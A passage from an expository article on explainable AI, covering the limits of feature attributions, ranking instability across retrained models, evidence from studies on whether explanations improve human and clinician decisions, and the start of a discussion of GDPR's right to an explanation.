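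The proof centers on models that depend on a single feature. Linearity and completeness give every other feature a score of zero, so that feature's score must equal the output at the input minus the average output at the baseline. Changing the function far from the input, where the baseline lies, changes this average without affecting the model's behavior near the input. The feature can therefore be given any score, whatever the model does near the input, so it is always possible to build one model that rises there and another that falls there with identical attributions.

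The same construction works for a model that ignores a feature near the input and one that responds to it, so a score of zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The same inference would be wrong for the refused applicant from the first section. Her income scores zero against a baseline with the same income, but another 2,000 dollars of income would have got her the loan.

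### What happened with trained networks

A theorem about all possible models may not describe the ones that training produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess endings, bacterial proteins and shellfish age) and three image datasets, and trained ten networks on each with different random seeds. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output.

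These runs gave the right answers for two tasks. In the recourse task, the user must judge whether increasing the feature raises the output more than decreasing it. In the spurious-feature task, she must judge whether moving the feature makes the output vary unusually much. She answers from the attribution alone, using its sign and size for recourse and only its size for spurious features.

Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in nearly all the experiments. Integrated gradients generally did worse with an all-zero baseline than with a baseline that set each feature to its minimum, but both often gave results near chance. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks. Both tasks concern small changes around the input, which these methods measure. The LIME in this comparison fitted a line to small random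 changes in the features, so its success may not carry over to the more common version that switches features off.

On images, every method was close to guessing. This doesn't contradict the better results for Grad-CAM in the previous section, because here each feature was a single pixel. It is still surprising that plain gradients failed, since a tenth of one pixel's range is a small change. Rounding may be part of the reason, since smaller changes to the pixel sometimes didn't change the output at all.

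### Are the bad cases rare?

The obvious objection to the theorem is that it describes each rule's performance only on the model where that rule does worst. If models like B's are very rare, a user could rely on the sign of an attribution and usually be right.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compare the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope there. They conclude that the signs differ for 25 to 50 percent of models.

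The result depends more on the baseline than the paper states. When $n = 2$, the sign is wrong for 31 percent of models with two equally weighted baselines, −0.8 and 0.8, but for only 2 percent with 0.8 as the only baseline, which also meets the published condition. The second figure is lower because the model's output has little room to change direction between 0.8 and 1. The average case therefore supports a narrower warning, that the sign of an attribution is a poor guide to the effect of small changes when the baseline is far from the input. Common baselines, such as an average customer or a black image, are often far from the input.

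*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes networks that attribute their outputs to groups of features, makes a different objection, that the theorem is unsurprising because a linear explanation can't capture a highly nonlinear model. But B's model has only one bend, and a bank could easily end up with a similar model. The paper also proves that ordinary attributions can fail on very simple functions if some features are correlated, and that attributions to groups of features can avoid this failure.

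In the most useful follow-up, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how simple a model has to be before explanations become reliable. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the output alone would allow. They prove that Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the depth is limited. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, and even for functions that always stay within a tiny distance of a straight line, because a small wiggle in the function at the input can give the gradient any value. Gradients become informative if both the slope and its rate of change are limited.

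Bilodeau and colleagues argue that a gradient always shows whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change, but how small depends on the model, and the gradient doesn't show this. A lender could help by publishing a limit on how fast the slope changes. If it guarantees a change of at most 2 per unit of credit, an applicant whose slope is +1 knows that the output will keep rising for at least another half unit, or 5,000 dollars. Without such a guarantee, she knows only whether the output is rising or falling at her exact position.

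Limiting steepness alone would not fix complete and linear methods, because A and B get the same attribution in the example even though no slope exceeds 4. "Informative" is also a low standard, since an explanation can meet it by ruling out some predictions without answering a particular applicant's question.

### Run the model instead

Anyone who can run the model doesn't need to infer its response from an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which change matters and then running the model with that change. For the refused applicant, a single run with the higher income would show that she would get the loan. Occlusion also runs the model on a changed input, but it tries only the baseline value, which may be far from any value she could reach.

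An auditor needs several runs to rule out that a feature matters. Suppose she wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more, and she knows that the output changes by at most 1 per unit of the feature. The feature must then move at least 0.01 to change the output by 0.01, so if such a change occurs, the output differs from its current value on at least a fifth of the range. Eleven runs at random points in the range therefore have at least a 91 percent chance of detecting a difference. A model that ignores the feature gives the same output every time, so this test never flags it by mistake.

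The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together. For a watermark covering ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a comparable effect more than 90 percent of the time. That is practical for a small image network, but testing every possible combination of pixels in a photograph this way would be infeasible. The auditor therefore has to suspect something specific, and may need a method like the average gradient outer product to decide where to look.

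Like removing features independently, changing one feature at a time can produce people who could not exist. If an applicant plans to take a second job, a sensible query would change her income, her working hours and anything else the job affects.

### Rankings that change after retraining

Even a complete description of how one network responds would not settle which features matter for the task, because another network might predict equally well in a different way. Suppose that every customer of a bank has exactly as many overdrafts ($x_2$) as missed payments ($x_1$), and consider two risk scores:

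$$f(x) = 1.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2, \qquad g(x) = 0.5\,x_1 + 1.5\,x_2$$

For a customer with two missed payments and two overdrafts, $f$ and $g$ both give 4. They agree on every customer the bank has, so no accuracy test on its data can tell them apart, but $f$ depends most on missed payments and $g$ on overdrafts. Statisticians call it the Rashomon effect when many models are almost equally accurate, a term Leo Breiman introduced in 2001.

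Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, derive a limit on feature rankings from this effect. They ask for three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model's attributions give one feature more importance than another, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking decides every pair, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of attributions.)

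No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models disagree as $f$ and $g$ do. A complete ranking has to put either missed payments or overdrafts first, and a stable one has to keep the same order for both models. If missed payments come first, the ranking is unfaithful to $g$, and if overdrafts come first, it is unfaithful to $f$. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The proof doesn't depend on how the attributions are calculated, so a more exact method would not help.

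(They describe the earlier theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist. That is a mistake, because Shapley values satisfy both. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions with both properties can be useless for certain questions.)

The harder question is when two such models will turn up. The paper's experiments show that the features must be about equally important as well as correlated, though its abstract suggests that correlation is enough. In loan data from Lending Club, an online lender, the correlation between a borrower's age and the length of her credit history was 0.86, but their order never became unstable because age contributed about three times as much. It is less clear how big the difference in importance has to be to keep the order stable. In two of the paper's simulations, the features had a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differed by 0.2,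 but their order changed 48 percent of the time in one and never in the other.

### How common is it?

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 models on each dataset, varying only the random seed, and ranked each model's features by their average absolute Shapley values. They counted a dataset as unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 was ranked in one order by three or more of the 20 models and in the opposite order by the rest. By this standard, 52 datasets (68 percent) were unstable. The rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for those with 20 or more.

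A dataset counts toward the 68 percent if even one pair among thousands is unstable, so the figure doesn't mean that 68 percent of rankings are wrong. Caraker and colleagues consider it conservative because 20 models will miss many unstable pairs. But 20 models can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. If the true chance of the less common order is only 5 percent, a pair still has a 7.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold. If 50 such pairs varied independently, at least one would cross it 98 percent of the time. This could explain part of the high rate among datasets with many features.

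All the models in the survey were boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Caraker and colleagues checked neural networks on only one of the datasets, which describes breast tumours with 30 measurements. Across 20 small networks, 380 of the 435 pairs of measurements were unstable, or 87 percent. Random sampling in the Shapley calculation explained little of this, since only 11 percent of pairs were unstable when they kept one network and repeated the calculation. For boosted trees, 37 percent of pairs were unstable, or 23 percent when every model was tested on the same patients.

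Correlation can't fully explain the networks' instability. Only about 69 percent of all pairs belonged to the same group of correlated measurements, so at least 79 of the 380 unstable pairs did not. Networks seem to find different solutions even where the data would allow a clear order.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on networks in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained 100 networks in each setting, on three tabular and two image datasets, varying the starting weights, the order of the training data and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) one at a time. To isolate differences in reasoning, they compared two networks' attributions only on inputs that both put in the same class. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced agreement about the most important features more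 than the other two changes did. On images, the effects of the three changes differed less. Having more networks of nearly equal accuracy did not necessarily mean more disagreement about features.

Retraining changes the explanations of some models but not others. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reports that on one set of gene data, boosted trees with different seeds converged on a single explanation, even though their accuracy varied. With a deep network on the same data, the signs of attributions flipped between seeds. The only way to know whether a particular lender's explanations are stable is therefore to retrain its model several times and compare the results. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) recommends using separate random seeds for training and for the Shapley calculation, so that an analyst can see which one causes a change. Taking more samples helps only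 if the cause is the calculation.

A lender could choose among near-equally accurate models to get the explanations it prefers. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) measures how much such models differ by finding the feature that the largest share of them rank among their most important, and subtracting that share from 1. If 15 of 20 models have income in their top three and no other feature is in the top three of more models, the result is 0.25. A value near 1 means that the models share hardly any important features, so a lender that wanted to avoid mentioning postcodes could probably find an accurate model whose explanations omit them and are still faithful to that model.

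### Averaging, and what it costs

Caraker and colleagues propose allowing ties in feature rankings. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance over all of them, and reports a tie when the difference between two features is too small to trust. In the bank's case, missed payments and overdrafts have the same average importance over $f$ and $g$, so they tie. On artificial data, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features changed order from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent.

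The number of models needed depends on how large the average difference in importance between two features, $\Delta$, is compared with its variation from one model to the next, $\sigma$. To keep the chance of a wrong order to about 5 percent, one needs roughly

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. If the difference is half as large as the variation, 11 models are enough. The largest perimeter and largest area of the cells in the tumour data have a ratio of only about 0.15, which requires about 120. With 25 models their order still changed 30 percent of the time. It never changed with 50, but the researchers had only 50 models to draw from, so every average over 50 was the same one.

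Training 25 boosted trees on a small table takes minutes, but training 25 copies of a large network could be far too expensive. The averaged ranking also describes what such models tend to rely on, not what the deployed model relies on. If $f$ refused a customer, it counted her missed payments three times as much as her overdrafts, so a report that the two are tied is false about her case. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that explaining one model and explaining a whole class of models are different goals. Averaging suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements matter for diagnosing tumours, but an applicant who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation of the model that made it.

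In a simulation of 6,602 refused loan applications with five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus, 43 percent of applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. This matters for legal notices that name the principal reasons for a refusal. Reporting correlated features as a group is often better than choosing between them. Missed payments and overdrafts together contribute the same amount in $f$ and $g$ for every customer the bank has, so a statement about the pair is faithful and stable. However, it doesn't tell the customer which of the two to reduce.

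She could ask the bank to run the model with fewer overdrafts, but retraining can change that result too. Suppose she needs to lower her risk score by 1. Under $g$, one fewer overdraft lowers it by 1.5, so she would qualify. If the bank has replaced $g$ with $f$ by the time she reapplies, the same improvement lowers her score by only 0.5, and the bank refuses her again. To give her reliable advice, the bank would have to test the change on several retrained models or promise to judge her next application with $g$.

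## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Even a faithful explanation of a model is useless if the person reading it decides no better than they would without it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by giving people predictions with and without them and counting mistakes. The participants range from online volunteers checking dog breed names to neurosurgeons grading brain tumours.

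### The comparison that matters

Suppose loan officers judge 70 percent of applications correctly on their own, 80 percent when they see a model's prediction, and 81 percent when they see the prediction and an explanation. A software company could truthfully report that its "explainable AI" raised accuracy by 11 points, but 10 of them came from the prediction. To find out what the explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see both with people who see only the prediction.

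An explanation can help people make better decisions and still leave them less accurate than the model alone. If it judges 85 percent of applications correctly by itself, for example, the officers do worse than that even with an explanation.

Average accuracy combines two abilities, accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) call reliance appropriate if a person follows the model when its estimate is better than their own and ignores it when it is worse. Following a worse estimate is over-reliance, and ignoring a better one is under-reliance. An explanation that only makes people more trusting reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. If the model is usually right, average accuracy goes up even though nobody has become better at spotting its mistakes.

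### The average effect is small

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. In every study, participants chose from a set of given answers, and each condition had different participants. Haag expressed each effect as the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varies between individuals.

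| People with output and explanation, compared with | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no support | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with the output alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If accuracy follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that a randomly chosen person with support is more accurate than a randomly chosen person without it about 64 percent of the time. For an effect of 0.09, the figure is 52.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction.

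Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers did not report how they assigned people to groups. Adding an explanation had an effect of 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in studies at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the true effect may be zero. Bias does not seem to have similarly inflated the comparison with no support, where the low-risk studies found a larger effect than the others (0.62 against 0.37), although that difference could be due to chance.

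The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples from the data, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would have changed the output. The interval for examples runs from −0.14 to 0.27, so examples could be considerably better than attributions or slightly harmful.

The data only weakly support Haag's conclusion that explanations help or harm depending on how well they fit the task, though it may be true. Chance could explain only about half of the variation between the 68 results, and five unusual results caused most of the rest. Without those five, the average effect was 0.10 and the share of variation that chance could not explain fell to 15 percent, roughly what one would expect if explanations gave a similar small benefit nearly everywhere.

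The meta-analysis covers only how accurately people choose while they can see the explanation. Haag excluded studies in which people saw explanations afterwards to learn from them, and studies that asked people to predict the model's output.

### Can people spot a classifier's mistakes?

An accurate model makes few mistakes, so ordinary tests reveal little about whether explanations help people notice them. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, deliberately made mistakes common. They showed 320 lay people photographs with an image network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. A third of the images in their collection were correctly labelled, a third were unaltered but mislabelled, and a third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the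 network.

One group of participants saw nothing else. Two others also saw a heatmap, either from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence. A fourth group saw a heatmap from an unrelated program that marks the most prominent object in a picture. The last group saw the three most similar training images with the predicted label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, including many everyday objects, and for a set of 120 dog breeds.

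| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap from the unrelated program | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

People did about as well with heatmaps from a program that used no information about the network as they did with Grad-CAM's. Any help from the heatmaps probably came from drawing attention to the object, not from showing how the network reached its label.

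Heatmaps appear more helpful when the test uses only ordinary photographs and the classifier's mistakes are as rare as they normally are. On ImageNet, an automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8 percent of the time, and those who saw the best of the three heatmaps 88.8 percent. On dog images, the automatic rule was right 81.1 percent of the time. People who saw similar images reached 82.9 percent, but those who saw heatmaps or only the confidence did worse than the rule.

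Showing people similar images helps if they can see how the images differ. When the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the three lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. The heatmap only highlighted the bird. But few lay people can tell a Gordon setter from a mountain dog, and on adversarial dog images every kind of explanation tended to make people accept wrong labels.

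This experiment is also relevant to kernel methods, because the network's internal representation determined which images counted as similar. But participants saw no weights, and Engel and colleagues found that a few training examples rarely account for much of an output. Similar images can therefore help a person check an answer without explaining how the network produced it.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two earlier experiments with non-experts, one on tabular data and one on text, in which examples were the only explanations that improved performance. On the tabular data, people with feature attributions did worse than people with no AI advice. These findings fit the ImageNet result but not Haag's averages, so examples are probably better only for some tasks.

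Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. Those shown similar images were right 76.7 percent of the time, and those shown Grad-CAM heatmaps 68.0 percent. One group had six people and the other five, so this shows little more than that experts can struggle with heatmaps too. Automatic scores could not replace testing people, because how well a heatmap covered the labelled object had a correlation of at most 0.22 with how often people judged the image correctly.

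### Can people predict what a model will do?

If an explanation gives people a working understanding of a model, they should be able to predict its output for a new case. *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested this with 149 German estate agents. Half of them saw plots, based on Shapley values, of how an AI's price estimate for an apartment depended on each of eight features, such as living space and year of construction. All the agents later guessed what price the AI would predict for particular apartments. The paper reports no change in the agents' understanding of the AI, even though those who saw the plots had to pass a comprehension question first.

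People who look for faults in a model may hardly use the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues cite a debugging experiment by Adebayo and colleagues in which participants relied heavily on the model's predicted labels instead of the attribution maps. This makes sense, since anyone who sees a husky labelled as a wolf knows the model is wrong without consulting a map. People need the map when the label is right for the wrong reason, but a correct label gives them no prompt to study it.

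### Clinicians: trust and performance

Doctors are trained to read scans, so they should be better placed than lay people to use explanations of them. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34.

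The second count includes improvements that came from the AI's prediction, so it is weaker evidence for explanations than it seems. One of the 23 positive results comes from a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a SmoothGrad heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31 percent of the decisions that surgeons changed because of it were wrong.

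Most of the studies were also small, with ten or fewer evaluators in about two thirds of them. Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60 percent of the studies at high risk of bias, automatically including any with fewer than ten evaluators. None of the eight low-risk studies found that heatmaps improved diagnosis. In one, 28 clinicians assessing possible breast cancers became less accurate as the AI showed them more detail about its reasoning, while their trust stayed the same. In another, 45 emergency physicians used an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps on chest X-rays of real patients during the COVID-19 pandemic and, according to the review, did not change their diagnoses. Other low-risk studies reported favourable opinions of heatmaps but did not test diagnosis.

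Clinicians are poor judges of how well they understand explanations. In a low-risk study of 27 ophthalmologists, many overestimated their understanding. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), psychologists at a Danish online clinic said in interviews that seeing the features for and against a prediction supported their trust because it resembled their own reasoning. The interviews can't show whether that trust was justified.

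Explanations can also lower trust. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained that heatmaps for a muscle disease were "very broad and generic" and highlighted the wrong areas. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. This distrust was useful if the heatmaps were faithful, but if they were not, the radiologists may have rejected a good model because of a bad explanation.

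### Are examples and concepts better?

Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations based on examples or on medical concepts, such as anatomical landmarks. In one study, 16 readers improved from 78.8 to 80.9 percent when they saw similar past cases. In another, ten clinicians who saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis side by side became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI. Three studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison of explanation types. In two of them, radiologists rated attribution maps poorly or were no better at finding lesions with them. In the third, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately with interactive concept-based explanations.

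These results justify larger experiments, but they don't yet establish that examples or concepts work better. The review considers its strongest evidence for examples to be a study of 118 people who were not medical experts. They preferred counterfactual images to LIME and relevance propagation on measures such as trust and satisfaction, which are again perceptions. In a study of six clinicians, prototypes and concept scores raised confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with local feature-based explanations than with prototypes.

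Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a junior obstetrician to estimate the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images. The participants worked first alone, then with a network's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an example-based explanation, which compared parts of the image with training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate and to 14.3 with the explanation as well. The last improvement was not significant, and it could also reflect practice, because everyone completed the stages in the same order.

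The effect of explanations varied widely between participants. Some did worse with explanations than without them, and nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped had generally improved more. The network's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy its estimates. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. However, sonographers normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye, so the task was unfamiliar.

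### A deliberately biased model

The strongest test of whether explanations protect patients from a bad model is a randomised experiment with 457 clinicians, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in December 2023. Ud Din and colleagues do not include it among their 51 studies, although it had more than half as many participants as those studies combined.

Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to The Hospitalist, accuracy was the share of assessments that were correct.

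Clinicians assessed two cases without AI to establish a baseline, and six others with a model's ratings for the diseases. Three of those six had ratings from a standard model and three from a biased one. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see heatmaps of what the model had used, and 231 to see no heatmaps.

The biased models relied on features that should not have decided the diagnosis. One gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of this model's heatmaps. It highlights the bones instead of the lungs because the researchers had trained the network to predict age, and bone density changes with age. Another model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight patients, and its heatmaps highlighted body fat, according to one of the researchers, cited in Axios'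 *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0 percent. The table shows how far it changed, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Ratings alone | Ratings and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

For the biased models, heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore can't rule out some protection, but even a 7.2-point recovery would leave more than a third of the loss.

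This result is discouraging because the explanations did reveal that the network was using the wrong evidence, diagnosing pneumonia from collarbones. But to act on this, a clinician has to know that the colours show what influenced the rating, notice that the lungs are dark, and conclude that she should disregard the rating, all while working on a difficult case. Jabbour similarly argues that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates.

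An auditor would find the bias easier to spot, because she could compare heatmaps for hundreds of patients and see that the bones were bright in all of them. Each clinician saw only three cases from biased models. The experiment is evidence against using heatmaps as a safeguard at the bedside, but not against using them to test a model before a hospital buys it.

### Where are the clinical trials?

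The *JAMA* experiment was a survey with written cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Ud Din and colleagues searched for studies up to November 2025 and found no randomised controlled trial of explanations in clinical use and no study that measured whether patients did better. Only four of the 51 studies they reviewed took place with real or nearly real patients. One of these, on narrowed neck arteries, reported significantly better diagnosis at three centres, while the study of emergency physicians found no change.

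More recent work with doctors has begun to separate good advice from bad. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians whose accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent when a language model advised them. The table covers questions on which the physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right. It shows how often the physicians then settled on the right answer, with and without a supporting citation for the advice.

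| Situation | Without citation | With citation |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: physician adopted its advice | 34% | 77% |
| Model wrong: physician kept her own answer | 92% | 35% |

A citation is a different kind of support from a feature attribution, but the figures show how persuasion can look like understanding. Suppose the model is right in 80 of 100 such disagreements. With these rates, physicians would end up with the right answer about 46 times without citations and 69 times with them, even though citations made them far worse at rejecting bad advice. If the model were right in only 40 of the 100, citations would reduce the number of right answers from 69 to 52. The break-even point is 57. (Citations were not necessarily the only difference, since the questions with citations may also have differed in other ways.)

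The same arithmetic is a reason to be cautious about studies that use mostly correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations. But the researchers tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so any explanation that made clinicians follow the advice more often would have improved their accuracy.

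*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review from June 2026, describes an experiment that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians with explanations did better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. In 11 of the review's 57 studies, clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but three of those 11 also found over-reliance or a related bias.

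### Why people accept bad advice

People may treat the existence of an explanation as evidence that an AI is competent. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls it the "white box paradox" when a persuasive explanation of wrong advice creates unwarranted trust. Ud Din and colleagues report that the ten clinicians in that study followed the AI's predictions 86 percent of the time, even though some cases were deliberately misclassified. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey of 33 physicians, *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), 88 percent agreed that an AI should explain its diagnosis, and half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. The trust figures from these two studies don't show how many would have trusted the same advice without an explanation.

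People may also not examine explanations closely enough to notice a fault. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In another experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heatmaps with or without numerical scores for image features did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians find highly reassuring.

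Even people who look carefully may not know enough to object, as with the dog breeds. A heatmap can make this worse because it often highlights the same object whether the label is right or wrong, so it seems to confirm either label. Explanations can also change how people weigh the evidence. Haag cites an investment experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which explanations shifted participants' attention between pieces of information and sometimes made their decisions worse.

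These mechanisms need different remedies. If people don't look closely, a system could have them enter their own diagnosis before they see its prediction, or show them evidence against that prediction, as in the study of ten clinicians described above. Neither is likely to help people who can't judge the evidence. They would benefit more from knowing how often the model is wrong on similar cases.

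### Would practice and feedback help?

Most experiments give people little chance to learn when an explanation is a sign that the AI may be wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had one session, no practice, about 30 tasks and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 studies gave such feedback in any condition.

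Unlike Haag, Berger and colleagues measure synergy, which is how much better the person and the AI perform together than the better of the two performs alone. In the loan officer example, Haag would count an explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 81 percent as beneficial. Berger and colleagues would report negative synergy, because the model alone reaches 85 percent.

| Studies with explanations | Results analysed | Synergy | 95% interval |
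|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The estimated difference was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This suggests that people need feedback to learn what a good or bad explanation looks like before explanations can help them decide when to follow the AI.

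The evidence is still thin. The effect with feedback may be zero, and none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their conclusions tentative and think averages over a whole session understate what people have learned by the end. A convincing experiment would assign both feedback and explanations at random and measure performance in later trials.

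Feedback is also hardest to get for many high-stakes decisions. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have. A radiologist might learn from a biopsy whether a reading was right, but usually only if someone was suspicious enough to order one. Lenders and hospitals could instead train people on old cases with known outcomes, including some the model got wrong. Nguyen and colleagues gave participants five practice questions with answers, but that was evidently not enough for the dog breeds.

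### Knowing when to delegate

An explanation might also help people by showing them the limits of their own judgement, which was the main subject of *Knowing (Not) to Know*. The estate agents had to price four apartments and could delegate any of them to the AI, but they had to choose without seeing its estimate. A price counted as correct if it was within 10 percent of the listing, and the ten most accurate agents received a 50-euro bonus.

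Agents who had not seen the plots expected to get 54.2 percent of the prices right but got 10.8 percent. Those who had seen them expected 43.7 percent and got 14.4 percent. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but overconfidence fell from 43.3 to 29.3 percentage points. The agents' opinion of the AI's accuracy did not change significantly, so the plots seem to have made them less confident in their own judgment.

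The paper reports that agents with the plots also delegated more often and more effectively. It says the same conclusion is supported by a second experiment, in which 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether loans would be repaid. Participants' confidence fell mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own. For example, a loan officer who sees that the model gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client may realise that she has been judging new clients badly and delegate those cases to it.

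This is a real benefit, and it comes from explaining the whole model once, before people start work. But the agents were so overconfident that almost anything that lowered their confidence would have made it more accurate. The researchers had also trained both AIs to predict well. A biased model's reasoning differs from an expert's too, so a doctor who sees a model's pneumonia rating jump at age 80 might doubt her own judgement when she should doubt the model. An experiment that included a bad model would show whether explanations help people decide when to delegate or just make them delegate more.

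## Do these explanations meet legal duties to explain a decision?

A borrower who is refused a loan may have a legal right to an explanation, even if explanations don't make decisions more accurate. She needs to know what information the lender used, whether any of it was wrong, and what she could change. The European Union, the United States and Canada have different rules, so an explanation that is sufficient in one may not be in another.

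### A ten-euro phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people subject to an automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In many cases they can also demand human review and contest the decision. But the word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage, so lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation.

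In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had found that she could not afford the contract.

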